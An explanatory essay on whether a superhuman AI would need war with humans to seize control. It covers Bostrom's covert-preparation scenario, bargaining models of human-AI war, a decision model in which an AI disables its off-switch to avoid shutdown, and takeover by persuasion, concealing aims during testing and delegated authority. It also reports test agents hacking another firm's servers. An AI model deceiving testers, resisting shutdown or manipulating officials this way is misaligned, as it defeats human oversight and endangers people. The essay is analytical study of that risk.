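# Would a vastly superhuman AI need to fight humans for control, or is conflict among AIs more likely?

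## The question and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. Two claims challenge the usual fictional portrayal of a takeover as a war between people and machines. The first is that a vastly superhuman AI could take and hold control without open conflict, by persuading people, hiding its aims, accepting authority that people hand to it, or gaining economic power. The second is that, if several such AIs existed, conflict among them would be more likely than conflict with humans.

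Both claims depend heavily on how their terms are defined. A *vastly superhuman AI*, or superintelligence, is one that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all strategic, scientific and social tasks. A system that could plan better than any general staff, do research faster than any national programme and negotiate better than any foreign ministry would qualify, but a program that is superhuman only at chess would not.

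*Control* is the lasting ability to decide outcomes that matter, whatever humans later want. An AI that manages a pension fund has influence rather than control as long as the trustees can replace it. *Open conflict* is a contest in which both sides know they are opponents and at least one uses force or large-scale sabotage. This includes an air strike on a data centre whose AI is resisting, but not a lobbying campaign. *Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humans' ability to steer their future, with or without violence. A comfortable population that can no longer reverse any important decision has been disempowered. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers or users intended, as when a tutoring system pursues high test scores instead of students' learning.

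Under these definitions, there would be no open conflict if an AI killed its opponents before they knew they had an opponent, so a takeover without open conflict can still be violent. The absence of open conflict also doesn't mean the outcome is good for humans. An AI could come to power through contracts and elections and then leave people to starve, or it could win a short war and treat the survivors well.

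### Three readings of "need"

Asking whether such an AI would need to fight combines three questions: whether it could win without fighting, whether it would prefer to, and whether a fight would actually happen, which also depends on what humans and other AIs do. For example, a state that could win by ultimatum may still bomb because bombing is quicker, and a state that would rather not fight may be attacked anyway.

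*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the choice as a game between human authorities and an AGI (artificial general intelligence). The humans either trust the AI or move against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Δ is the AI's incentive to confront the humans. If Δ is negative and the humans trust the AI, it does best by cooperating, and both sides do well. If Δ is zero or positive, the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone). In that equilibrium, the humans move against the AI first, the AI fights, and both sides suffer heavy losses.

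That result assumes humans can tell roughly what Δ is. An AI that hid a positive Δ might keep their trust and get the payoff for a successful takeover. The paper counts that outcome as fighting, though by the definition above it might involve no open conflict. In the game, Δ could rise if the AI expected an imminent attack, so human fear of an AI that had meant to cooperate might give it a reason to fight.

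Other writers treat war as a failure of bargaining, and four of their terms matter here. The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions that both parties prefer to fighting. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 data centres, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect to end up with 40 on average by fighting, so the range includes every split that gives both sides more than 40. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. For example, a government might offer to keep an AI running permanently if it gives up its hidden copies, but the AI might doubt that the government would keep its promise once the copies were gone. A *power shift* is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. If an AI's chance is one in ten this year and six in ten next year, its opponent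 has a reason to act now. *Collusion* is cooperation among AIs that serves them against the interests of the humans who rely on them, such as two AI auditors approving each other's faulty work.

### Why an AI might seek control at all

The question matters only if some AI would want control. The usual argument that one would is that resources and survival help with almost any goal. A system whose only aim was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would make more progress with more computers, and it would have to stay switched on. Controlling the people who own the computers and the switch would help it do both. The argument doesn't assume that the system hates humans or values power for its own sake. Philosophers call the motive *instrumental* because power is a means to another goal.

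The argument assumes that the AI can plan, that its goal is large or long-lasting enough for extra resources to matter, and that the expected gain outweighs the risk of getting caught. A system with a small task due by Friday might meet none of these conditions.

Critics dispute that AIs would have such motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that natural selection shaped the human drives toward dominance and acquisition, and that a superintelligent AI need not share them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said there is no reason to build machines with a drive for self-preservation. Pinker's point is a good reply to people who project human ambition onto machines, but it is weaker against the instrumental argument, in which the AI seeks power because power is useful to it. LeCun's point would be stronger if developers could choose exactly which goals a system ends up with, but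 with a misaligned AI they have, by definition, failed to do that.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of a machine far more intelligent than humans goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

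In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the case of an AI that is not docile. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, summarises his takeover scenario in four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that can help improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities increase sharply. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes human control. In the last phase it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

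The covert preparation phase of Bostrom's scenario is the most relevant to the first claim. During it the AI might earn or steal money, buy computing power, and persuade or pay people to act for it, and the humans involved would not know that they had an opponent. The scenario still includes a fight, which the secrecy is meant to make short and one-sided. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, similarly argues in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would avoid causing alarm until it was confident of succeeding in a first strike. MIRI expects any period in which the AI still needs humans to be brief. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks that the AI might instead gather resources and influence for years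 or even decades. The disagreement is partly about how soon such an AI could do without people, and partly about the risk of waiting, which would be too great over decades if a rival were close behind.

Bostrom also mentions ways an AI could take control without a strike, through political processes, financial markets or the flow of information. He describes an AI so secure that it never bothers to attack humans. It covers the Earth with power plants and computing facilities, and humans die from the loss of their habitat.

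Such an AI would hold what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. His closest historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to set up a world government by force. He lists restraints on a human government, including moral limits, aversion to risk, the danger of betrayal by insiders, and the harm and expense of using force. He thinks that several of these would restrain a single AI less. The harm and expense also shrink as the lead grows. A state that could disarm every rival at the press of a button, with nobody hurt, would be more tempted to take control, and a state with a still greater lead might avoid fighting altogether by persuading foreign populations to lay down their arms.

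If the holder fully used its lead, the result would be a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest decision-maker that no one inside or outside can overturn. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) introduced the word as a neutral term. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton, even a machine that kept order so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. A good singleton could prevent arms races, but a bad one would leave no other state to invade it, compete with it or take in its refugees.

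The alternative is a *multipolar world*, in which several agents are powerful but none can dominate the rest. Bostrom argues in the book that the outcome depends mostly on how fast AI improves and how far ahead the leading project is. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the second country trailed the first by roughly one to sixty months. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, even a short lead would probably leave it without a serious rival, whereas several projects would get there at about the same time if the transition took decades.

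The middle case is less obvious, because two projects can overlap and one can still end up with a decisive advantage. Suppose the climb takes a year, with nine slow months and then three very fast ones, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader finishes at month twelve, after the projects have overlapped for half a year, but the follower doesn't reach its fast stage until month fifteen.

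Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that this is likely. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he wrote that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities changed rapidly. He thought a firm that grew economically dominant would be more likely to lose its assets to governments with armies than to take over the world's resources. If he is right, a multipolar world, the setting for the second claim, is more likely.

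### Three ranges of capability

The answer to the title question may change as AI improves relative to humanity, so it helps to separate three ranges.

In the lowest range, AI is weaker than humanity as a whole. It would lose an open fight, and it would have trouble winning by stealth because people could notice and correct what it did. Present systems are in this range. During a test at OpenAI in summer 2026, AI agents unexpectedly found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. This did real damage, but it took far less ability than outmatching the best human organisations at nearly all strategic, scientific and social tasks would.

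In the middle range, the two sides are comparable and each has a real chance of winning. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), considers only this case, in which AI has broadly human capabilities. He argues that war is a serious possibility because each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength and trust its promises. His conclusion does not automatically apply to a superintelligence, because when one side is certain to win, there is less for the two sides to misjudge.

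In the highest range, AI is far superior to humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the leverage humans would still have. They can affect an AI through what they provide, such as labour and chips, and through the harm they can do to it. Superior strategy quickly reduces their ability to harm the AI. Their leverage as providers may last longer, and it depends on the AI's *independence*, the share of its full output that it could still produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI with an independence of one tenth would lose nine tenths of its output if human society collapsed. However capable it was, it would have good reason not to start a war that wrecked the power grid, a reason that disappears as independence approaches one.

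Some critics doubt that the highest range exists in any form that matters. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. This report defines a superintelligence by what it can accomplish. Davis's objection still applies under that definition, but it becomes a doubt about whether making systems cleverer would ever produce a superintelligence.

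The ranges measure AI only against humanity, so two AIs could both be far superior to humans and still be evenly matched. Each might then have little to fear from people but a great deal to fear from the other. This is the simplest reason to expect the worst fighting to be among AIs, and it also explains why the two claims can both be true.

### Who fights whom

The table sets out the four combinations, with one example of each.

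| | AIs do not fight each other | AIs fight each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans and AIs do not fight** | Governments and firms hand decisions to one AI until nobody can take them back. | Two AIs that already run rival economies sabotage each other's power supply while humans look on. |
| **Humans and AIs fight** | Several AIs collude to resist, by force, a human attempt to shut them down. | An AI at war with a rival seizes power stations, and the armies that guard them shoot back. |

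The first claim is about the top row. The second compares the right-hand column with the bottom row, which overlap in the bottom right cell, where conflict among AIs has drawn humans in. Someone who expects a single AI can accept the first claim and see no point in the second, while a person who expects several can accept both, or can think that rivalry among AIs is what would bring AIs into conflict with people.

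Real events might be harder to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, suggested in a comment under Grace's post that a takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with an AI manipulating events behind the scenes or advising one side. Millions could die in such a war, but if nobody recognised the AI as an opponent, it would not be in open conflict with humans, and the case would belong in the top left cell with the quiet handover of decisions.

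## When rational parties fight instead of bargaining

Opposed interests alone do not explain a war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could otherwise keep, so they could usually do better by agreeing on roughly the outcome they expect from a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational governments from making such a deal. Goldstein applies his answer to humans and AIs.

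### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability p, and B wins with probability 1 − p. Powell (2006) writes the model this way in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Fearon's original model subtracts a separate cost from each side's payoff, a difference that matters when one side is far stronger.

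A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, so A will accept any share at least that large. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so B will let A have at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range lies between these two limits. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, A's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range as in the example of two AIs disputing 100 data centres.

The upper limit minus the lower limit is d, so the range is as wide as the loss that war would cause, whatever the odds. Changing the odds only shifts the range toward one side. If d is 0.2, an AI with a 90% chance of beating humans could hold out for 72% of the resources, and humans would do better to concede anything up to 92% than to fight. The AI's strength would therefore get it a better deal, but wouldn't give it a reason to go to war.

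This result assumes that both sides accept there is a true chance of victory, even if neither knows it exactly, and that neither enjoys gambling with the stakes. An AI could easily break the second assumption. If its goal required at least 70 of the 100 data centres, a guaranteed 60 would be worthless to it, and it would prefer a war that gave it an even chance of ending up with the 80 that survived. Fearon doubts that many national leaders have been gamblers of this kind, with Hitler as a possible exception, but his observation is about people who rose to lead states and is weak evidence about a newly trained machine.

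The stakes must also be divisible. Fearon thinks they usually are, because the parties can add payments, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that even when the prize can't be divided, some deals are better than war. He sees the obstacle as the parties' inability to commit to keeping those deals.

### Disagreement about who would win

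The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose an AI puts its chance of winning at 70%, while humans put it at 40%. With d at 0.2, the AI wants at least 0.56 and humans will concede no more than 0.52. In general, a deal becomes impossible when the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here. The more destructive a war would be, the further apart the estimates can be before a deal becomes impossible. If war would destroy half of everything, two sides that were each certain of victory could still settle for half each.

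Rational opponents would want to correct such a costly mistake, so Fearon asked why they don't share what they know. He answered that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to mislead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct this, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and because explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. An AI that had found a security flaw in the software controlling a power grid would face the same problem. Demonstrating the flaw would prove the AI's strength but also let engineers repair it.

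Goldstein expects disagreement to be unusually common between humans and AIs. Developers often measure AI with test questions, and there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. The two sides have never fought before, and they have different weaknesses. A nerve agent, for example, doesn't damage a server. Much of the fighting might also take place on computer networks. Researchers have little insight into how AI systems make decisions, and these systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

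All this makes the odds hard to judge, but Goldstein recognises that both sides might be uncertain in the same way and so still agree. He therefore gives reasons why their estimates might differ. AIs and humans might reason from the same data by different methods. Many people might assume that AIs can only be docile tools, and so treat human victory as certain. Each side might also bluff, and a bluff works better when nobody has a good estimate to compare it with.

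Of these reasons, only bluffing clearly meets Fearon's standard for a war between fully rational parties. Two such parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so overconfidence and incompatible methods of reasoning count as failures of rationality. Goldstein presents his argument as a worst case in which war breaks out even though both sides play their best strategy, and human complacency does not fit that description. The other reasons may still be just as dangerous. Fearon suspected that limits on reasoning might cause more disagreements about relative power than secret information does.

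Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, which would reduce this risk. They would not prevent every war, though, because two sides can agree completely about the odds and still fight. Powell points to long civil wars, in which both sides know each other's strength well after a few years but keep fighting.

### Preventive war

In such cases the parties may have a commitment problem. The most important one for AI arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI share resources that produce 1 unit in each of ten periods. Humans would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance from the second period onward. The winner of a war gets the output for all the remaining periods, but the war destroys a fifth of it.

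Fighting now is worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 units to humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most everything in the first period, which is 1 unit. After that, it only has to leave them what they could expect from fighting at their new odds, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 units per period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.16 = 2.44 units, so humans do better by attacking.

This leaves both sides worse off. War gives the AI an expected 3.2 units, whereas splitting every period's output 55 to 45 in the humans' favour would give the AI 4.5 units and humans 5.5. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 0.64 units per period from a war and would have no reason to keep accepting 0.45. Humans can foresee this, so they have little reason today to rely on a promise to maintain the split.

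The figure of 2.44 assumes that the AI dictates terms once it is stronger. If humans could still make the offers, they would have to leave the AI its 0.64 and keep 0.36 themselves. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 9(0.36) = 4.24 units, which is still less than 4.8. With a smaller decline, the outcome can depend on who sets the terms. If the humans' chance fell only to 0.5, peace would be worth at most 4.6 units under the AI's terms and 6.4 under their own.

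Powell gives a general condition for the case in which the declining side makes the offers and both sides care about the distant future. War follows if the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. With d at 0.2, that again means a fall of more than 25 percentage points. Likewise, no peaceful split is stable if each side's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it attacks first than when it waits to be attacked. A surprise attack on computer systems might well give an advantage that large.

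In a preventive war, the declining side usually starts the fighting. Here that side is humans, although the AI might anticipate them and strike first. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect a later attack. An AI that intended to rise entirely by lawful and peaceful means could therefore give humans a reason to bomb its data centres, if they saw where its rise was leading and could not rely on its promises.

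Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift quickly because more data and computing power have predictably improved AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AIs may increasingly help build their successors. His historical parallels include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent such a shift. But history doesn't suggest that these shifts always lead to war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, but Fearon finds it hard to argue that this fear alone caused the First World War. He thinks it made Germany more willing to run risks that had other causes.

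A rising side can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities would have a similar effect, provided humans could check that the AI kept to the cap.

### Bargaining over the off-switch

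Some bargains would change the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in a dispute over whether humans may switch an AI off. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and so do humans who give it up. He thinks an AI's right to improve itself raises the same problem, and he sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right would shift some power.

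He may be too pessimistic about limited rights. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the parties can avoid war through a long series of adjustments if small concessions cause only small changes in the odds of victory. In the version of the model where war destroys a share d, war is certain only if a single concession moves the odds by at least d/(1 − d). Allowing an AI a little more computing power each year might stay below that threshold, but removing the only working off-switch might exceed it. Much would depend on whether engineers could divide control over the switch, for example by giving several independent groups the power to suspend different parts of the system.

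### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause of war, a lack of focal points, helps explain how far a war spreads more than why it begins. A focal point is a conspicuous line that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

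Human armies can often expect restraint from each other because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, and a ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that the parties publish price lists, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. Threatening a cluster would do little to deter an AI that kept copies of itself elsewhere.

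There are two reasons to doubt that missing focal points would make war more likely to start. First, Fearon says of a similar coordination problem that a small number of parties should be able to solve it by talking, and AIs could certainly talk to people. Second, missing focal points could make a war total, and the bargaining model implies that this prospect makes a deal easier to find beforehand, because a larger d widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

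### Sides that do not act as one

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker, which neither humanity nor a population of AIs would necessarily be. Goldstein replies that AIs could organise in stages, first going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling funds, arranging joint protection and even collecting taxes. They could also fight without a government, as loosely coordinated guerrillas do in a weak state.

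Divisions among humans might matter more. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that its country would be better off avoiding. Suppose a ruling party controls 90% of its country's resources while in office and 10% when out of office. It has a 30% chance of keeping office if it makes a deal with an AI, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources, the party would need a deal that gave the country about 96% of them to do as well as it would by fighting. The AI would concede at most 60%. Goldstein also mentions that leaders might start a conflict with AIs to distract voters from lost jobs.

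### When victory is cheap

So far the two sides have been roughly comparable. The table shows what happens as the AI's chance of winning rises and the share that war destroys falls.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | What a deal could leave humans | Disagreement that rules out a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% | over 25 points |
| 50% | 0.1% | 49.95% to 50.05% | over 0.1 points |
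| 99% | 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% | over 25 points |
| 99% | 0.1% | about 1.0% to 1.1% | over 0.1 points |

If the AI is 99% likely to win but a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, it may be willing to leave humans as much as 20.8% to avoid the destruction. If a war would destroy only 0.1%, the AI would leave humans at most about 1.1%, and any deal humans would accept would gain the AI at most 0.1% of the resources compared with war.

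An AI in that position would be nearly indifferent between bargaining and fighting, so it would have almost nothing to lose by going to war. If keeping the agreement used up slightly more than 0.1% of the resources, perhaps because the AI had to watch for sabotage, fighting would be the better choice. People who expect peace because they think such an AI has nothing to gain from a war overlook how little it would take to change its choice.

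Using a single d also hides which side loses more from war. Fearon's original version gives each side its own loss, so the AI's might be 0.001 while the humans', in lives, was 0.5. The AI would still insist on at least 98.9%, but humans would now prefer any settlement to a war, even one that left them with nothing. This widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but only by adding ones that are worse for humans. The threat of war protects people only if the AI would also lose a lot from it, as it would while it depended on human workers and power stations.

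Goldstein's argument covers only AIs of roughly human power. Goldstein says that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. Excluding vastly superhuman AIs from the argument does not imply that they would leave people alone.

### A model of the decision to confront

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, by Denis Saklakov, uses a model without bargaining. The AI earns a fixed reward at each step while it keeps running, and at each step there is a fixed probability that humans shut it down. The AI can accept that risk indefinitely, or it can take a one-off loss to "confront" humans, after which nobody can shut it down. It also discounts future rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of the same reward now.

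With that discount factor and a shutdown risk of 1% per step, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3 times the reward per step. Confronting is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 times the reward, minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict. Confronting is therefore better if the AI loses less than about 48.7 times the reward per step. For a less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10%, that threshold is only about 3.7 times the reward. With a factor of 0.5 and a risk of 50%, the AI would not confront even if it lost nothing in the conflict.

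In this model, the AI's only motive for confronting humans is the risk of shutdown. Cutting that risk from 1% to 0.1% per step would reduce the largest loss the patient AI would accept from a confrontation from 48.7 to about 8 times the reward, and with no risk at all it would have no reason to confront anyone. Humans' readiness to use the off-switch gives them control, but it also gives the AI a reason to fight. Both sides might be better off if humans could credibly promise to use the switch rarely, but the model includes no way to make that promise.

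The large threshold also depends on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure led to immediate shutdown, an AI with the same discount factor and shutdown risk would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer confrontation to cooperation, even if confrontation had no other downside.

Such an AI might also do better to wait. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if delay improved the AI's chances. If a free attempt had a 60% chance of success now and a 95% chance at the next step, trying now would be worth 59.4 times the reward per step, while waiting one step would be worth about 93.2 times that reward. If an AI's abilities are growing, its continued cooperation may therefore be weak evidence of its long-term intentions.

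In this result, "confront" includes disabling the off-switch and evading oversight as well as using force. Only force necessarily means open conflict, so the result does not show that open conflict would follow. If an AI lost 2 times the reward by quietly disabling the switch and 30 times the reward by fighting openly, both would be worthwhile by the formula, and a rational AI would choose the quiet method. In the model, a misaligned AI has a reason to escape human control, but the model does not establish whether anyone would notice.

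### Whether war is likeliest between equals

The bargaining range alone gives no reason to think open war is most likely when humans and AIs are about equally powerful, because its width does not depend on the odds of winning. If evenly matched opponents expected a longer and more destructive war than unequal ones would, their bargaining range would be wider and they would have a stronger reason to settle.

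The better argument is that bargaining has more ways to break down when the outcome is in doubt. When either side might win, honest estimates of the odds can differ widely, and the balance of power can shift a long way. Under Powell's condition, with d at 0.2, a preventive war requires the declining side's chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Once humans have less than a 25% chance, it can't fall that far. The risk of preventive war would therefore be highest while humans could still plausibly win but could see that they soon would not.

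Large gaps in power don't rule out war, however. Humans might fail to recognise the gap. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning but humans put it at 30%, then with d at 0.2, the AI would want at least 79% of the resources and humans would offer at most 44%. Weak parties also sometimes fight when they expect to lose. Fearon suggests that small states and groups may do so to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. And if the stronger side can win with few losses, a disagreement of a fraction of a percentage point about the odds is enough to prevent a deal, although the resulting attack might be over before humans could fight back. The case for linking comparable power to war is strongest for long wars with serious fighting on both sides. The same reasoning would apply to two evenly matched AIs.

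These models do not yield a probability of war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Humans could also stop the shift in power before it happens, an option the ten-period example left out. If they could hold their chance of winning at 0.6, peace would be worth between 4.8 and 6.8 units to them, depending on who set the terms, and they would gain nothing by attacking. A developer could do this by pausing training or withholding a new model, but that would not bind its competitors or stop an AI already running on computers the developer did not control.

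## How an AI could gain control without fighting

In the bargaining models, both sides know they are in dispute. If nobody saw an AI as an opponent, it might not have to bargain, because people might give it what it wanted and ask for nothing in return. It could gain control this way through persuasion, concealment, delegated authority or economic growth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts have said about advanced AI. Those who expect humans to lose control describe scenarios ranging from an AI that feigns cooperation and then suddenly takes over to a slow handover across politics and the economy.

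### Persuasion and political influence

An AI that sought power through persuasion would already have access to people through chat services, email and social media. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives several reasons why it might be more persuasive than a human. It can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it never tires, it has no reputation to protect, and it can learn from its conversations with everyone else. The people it influenced would see what looked like ordinary advice, campaigning or friendship.

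*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current AI systems persuade, run with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than the neutral chat did.

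| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
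| AI models | 6 | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters trailed the AIs in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 after it. Hackenburg and colleagues found no layperson or debater who reliably beat the AIs' average. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

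Most of the AIs' lead seems to have come from speed. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AIs to human speed and length, the AIs lost their lead over the coached debaters. Checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

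These results fit earlier work. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), large experiments that Hackenburg and others published in 2025 showed that adding factual detail did more to persuade people than using a bigger model or tailoring the message to the individual. Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues found that AIs persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. An advantage that depends on the volume of information is limited by how much people can read. A superintelligence might discover better methods, but experiments with present systems can't show whether they exist.

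In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI increased the average donation by about 21p. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7p.

The effects faded, however. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI could talk to the same people many times. If the leftover effects added up, seven conversations would leave a lasting shift of about 13 points, but the researchers didn't test whether they do.

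Governing a state is much harder than changing someone's opinion or small donation. The participants were paid volunteers, nobody argued the other side, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. A finance minister deciding whether to let an AI run the national payment system would have advisers, political rivals and a career to lose. Thousands of officials who had never spoken to the AI would then have to carry out the decision, and keep doing so after the next election. Hackenburg and colleagues add that identity checks could limit whom an AI can reach, and that it may have no advantage over friends or doctors people already trust.

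An AI might need to persuade only a few people. If a ten-member board supported a safeguard by six votes to four, changing one supporter's mind would remove the majority. The AI could work on that member for months, offering useful favours as well as arguments. Each attempt would risk exposure, because two officials who compared notes might find that it had told them different things.

### Concealing its aims

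An AI that hid its aims would earn developers' trust by doing well on tests. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how training might produce such an AI without anyone intending it. Developers keep the versions that score well, and a version that seeks influence has a reason to score well because developers give good performers more important work. In tests, it would behave much like a system that simply wanted to help.

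Careless testing could make influence-seeking systems more common. Suppose one candidate in a hundred seeks influence and passes each round of testing 99% of the time because it works out what the testers want, while honest candidates pass 90% of the time. Influence-seekers make up about 2.6% of the survivors after ten rounds and more than half after fifty. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, because the system might settle on roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to benefit from faking them.

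While the AI waited, people would see a useful product that earned money for its owners and gave sensible advice. Occasional failures might alert them, but Christiano worries that if people promptly fixed every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

The AI's incentives would change once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano thinks control might then pass to AIs violently, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, or quietly, in what he calls a "bloodless revolution". In a quiet takeover, military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignored it, and discover that every means of restoring discipline depended on the same machines. The AI's control would still rest on superior force, but there would be no bloodshed because machines would have already replaced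 the soldiers who might have resisted.

Concealment is risky because it has to work every time. If a plan required ten separate deceptions, each with a 95% chance of success, it would succeed only about 60% of the time. If each had a 99.9% chance, it would succeed 99% of the time, so a vastly superhuman AI might be able to rely on concealment even if a less capable one could not. But developers would probably build less capable systems with similar aims first, and the mistakes those systems made could reveal the problem if people investigated the causes instead of just training the AI to stop showing the symptoms.

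### Authority that people hand over

If people gave an AI authority because it made better decisions than they did, it might not need to deceive anyone. It would start by doing a limited job well. For example, a shipping company might let it choose routes, then suppliers, and then which ships to buy. Managers would approve each step because the previous one had saved money, and they would notice only that the company was running better.

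*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition would push even cautious organisations to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on close human oversight might lose business to one that let its AI act immediately. Governments would feel similar pressure from other governments, especially in defence. Each might prefer that everyone keep humans in charge, but none would want to be the only one doing so.

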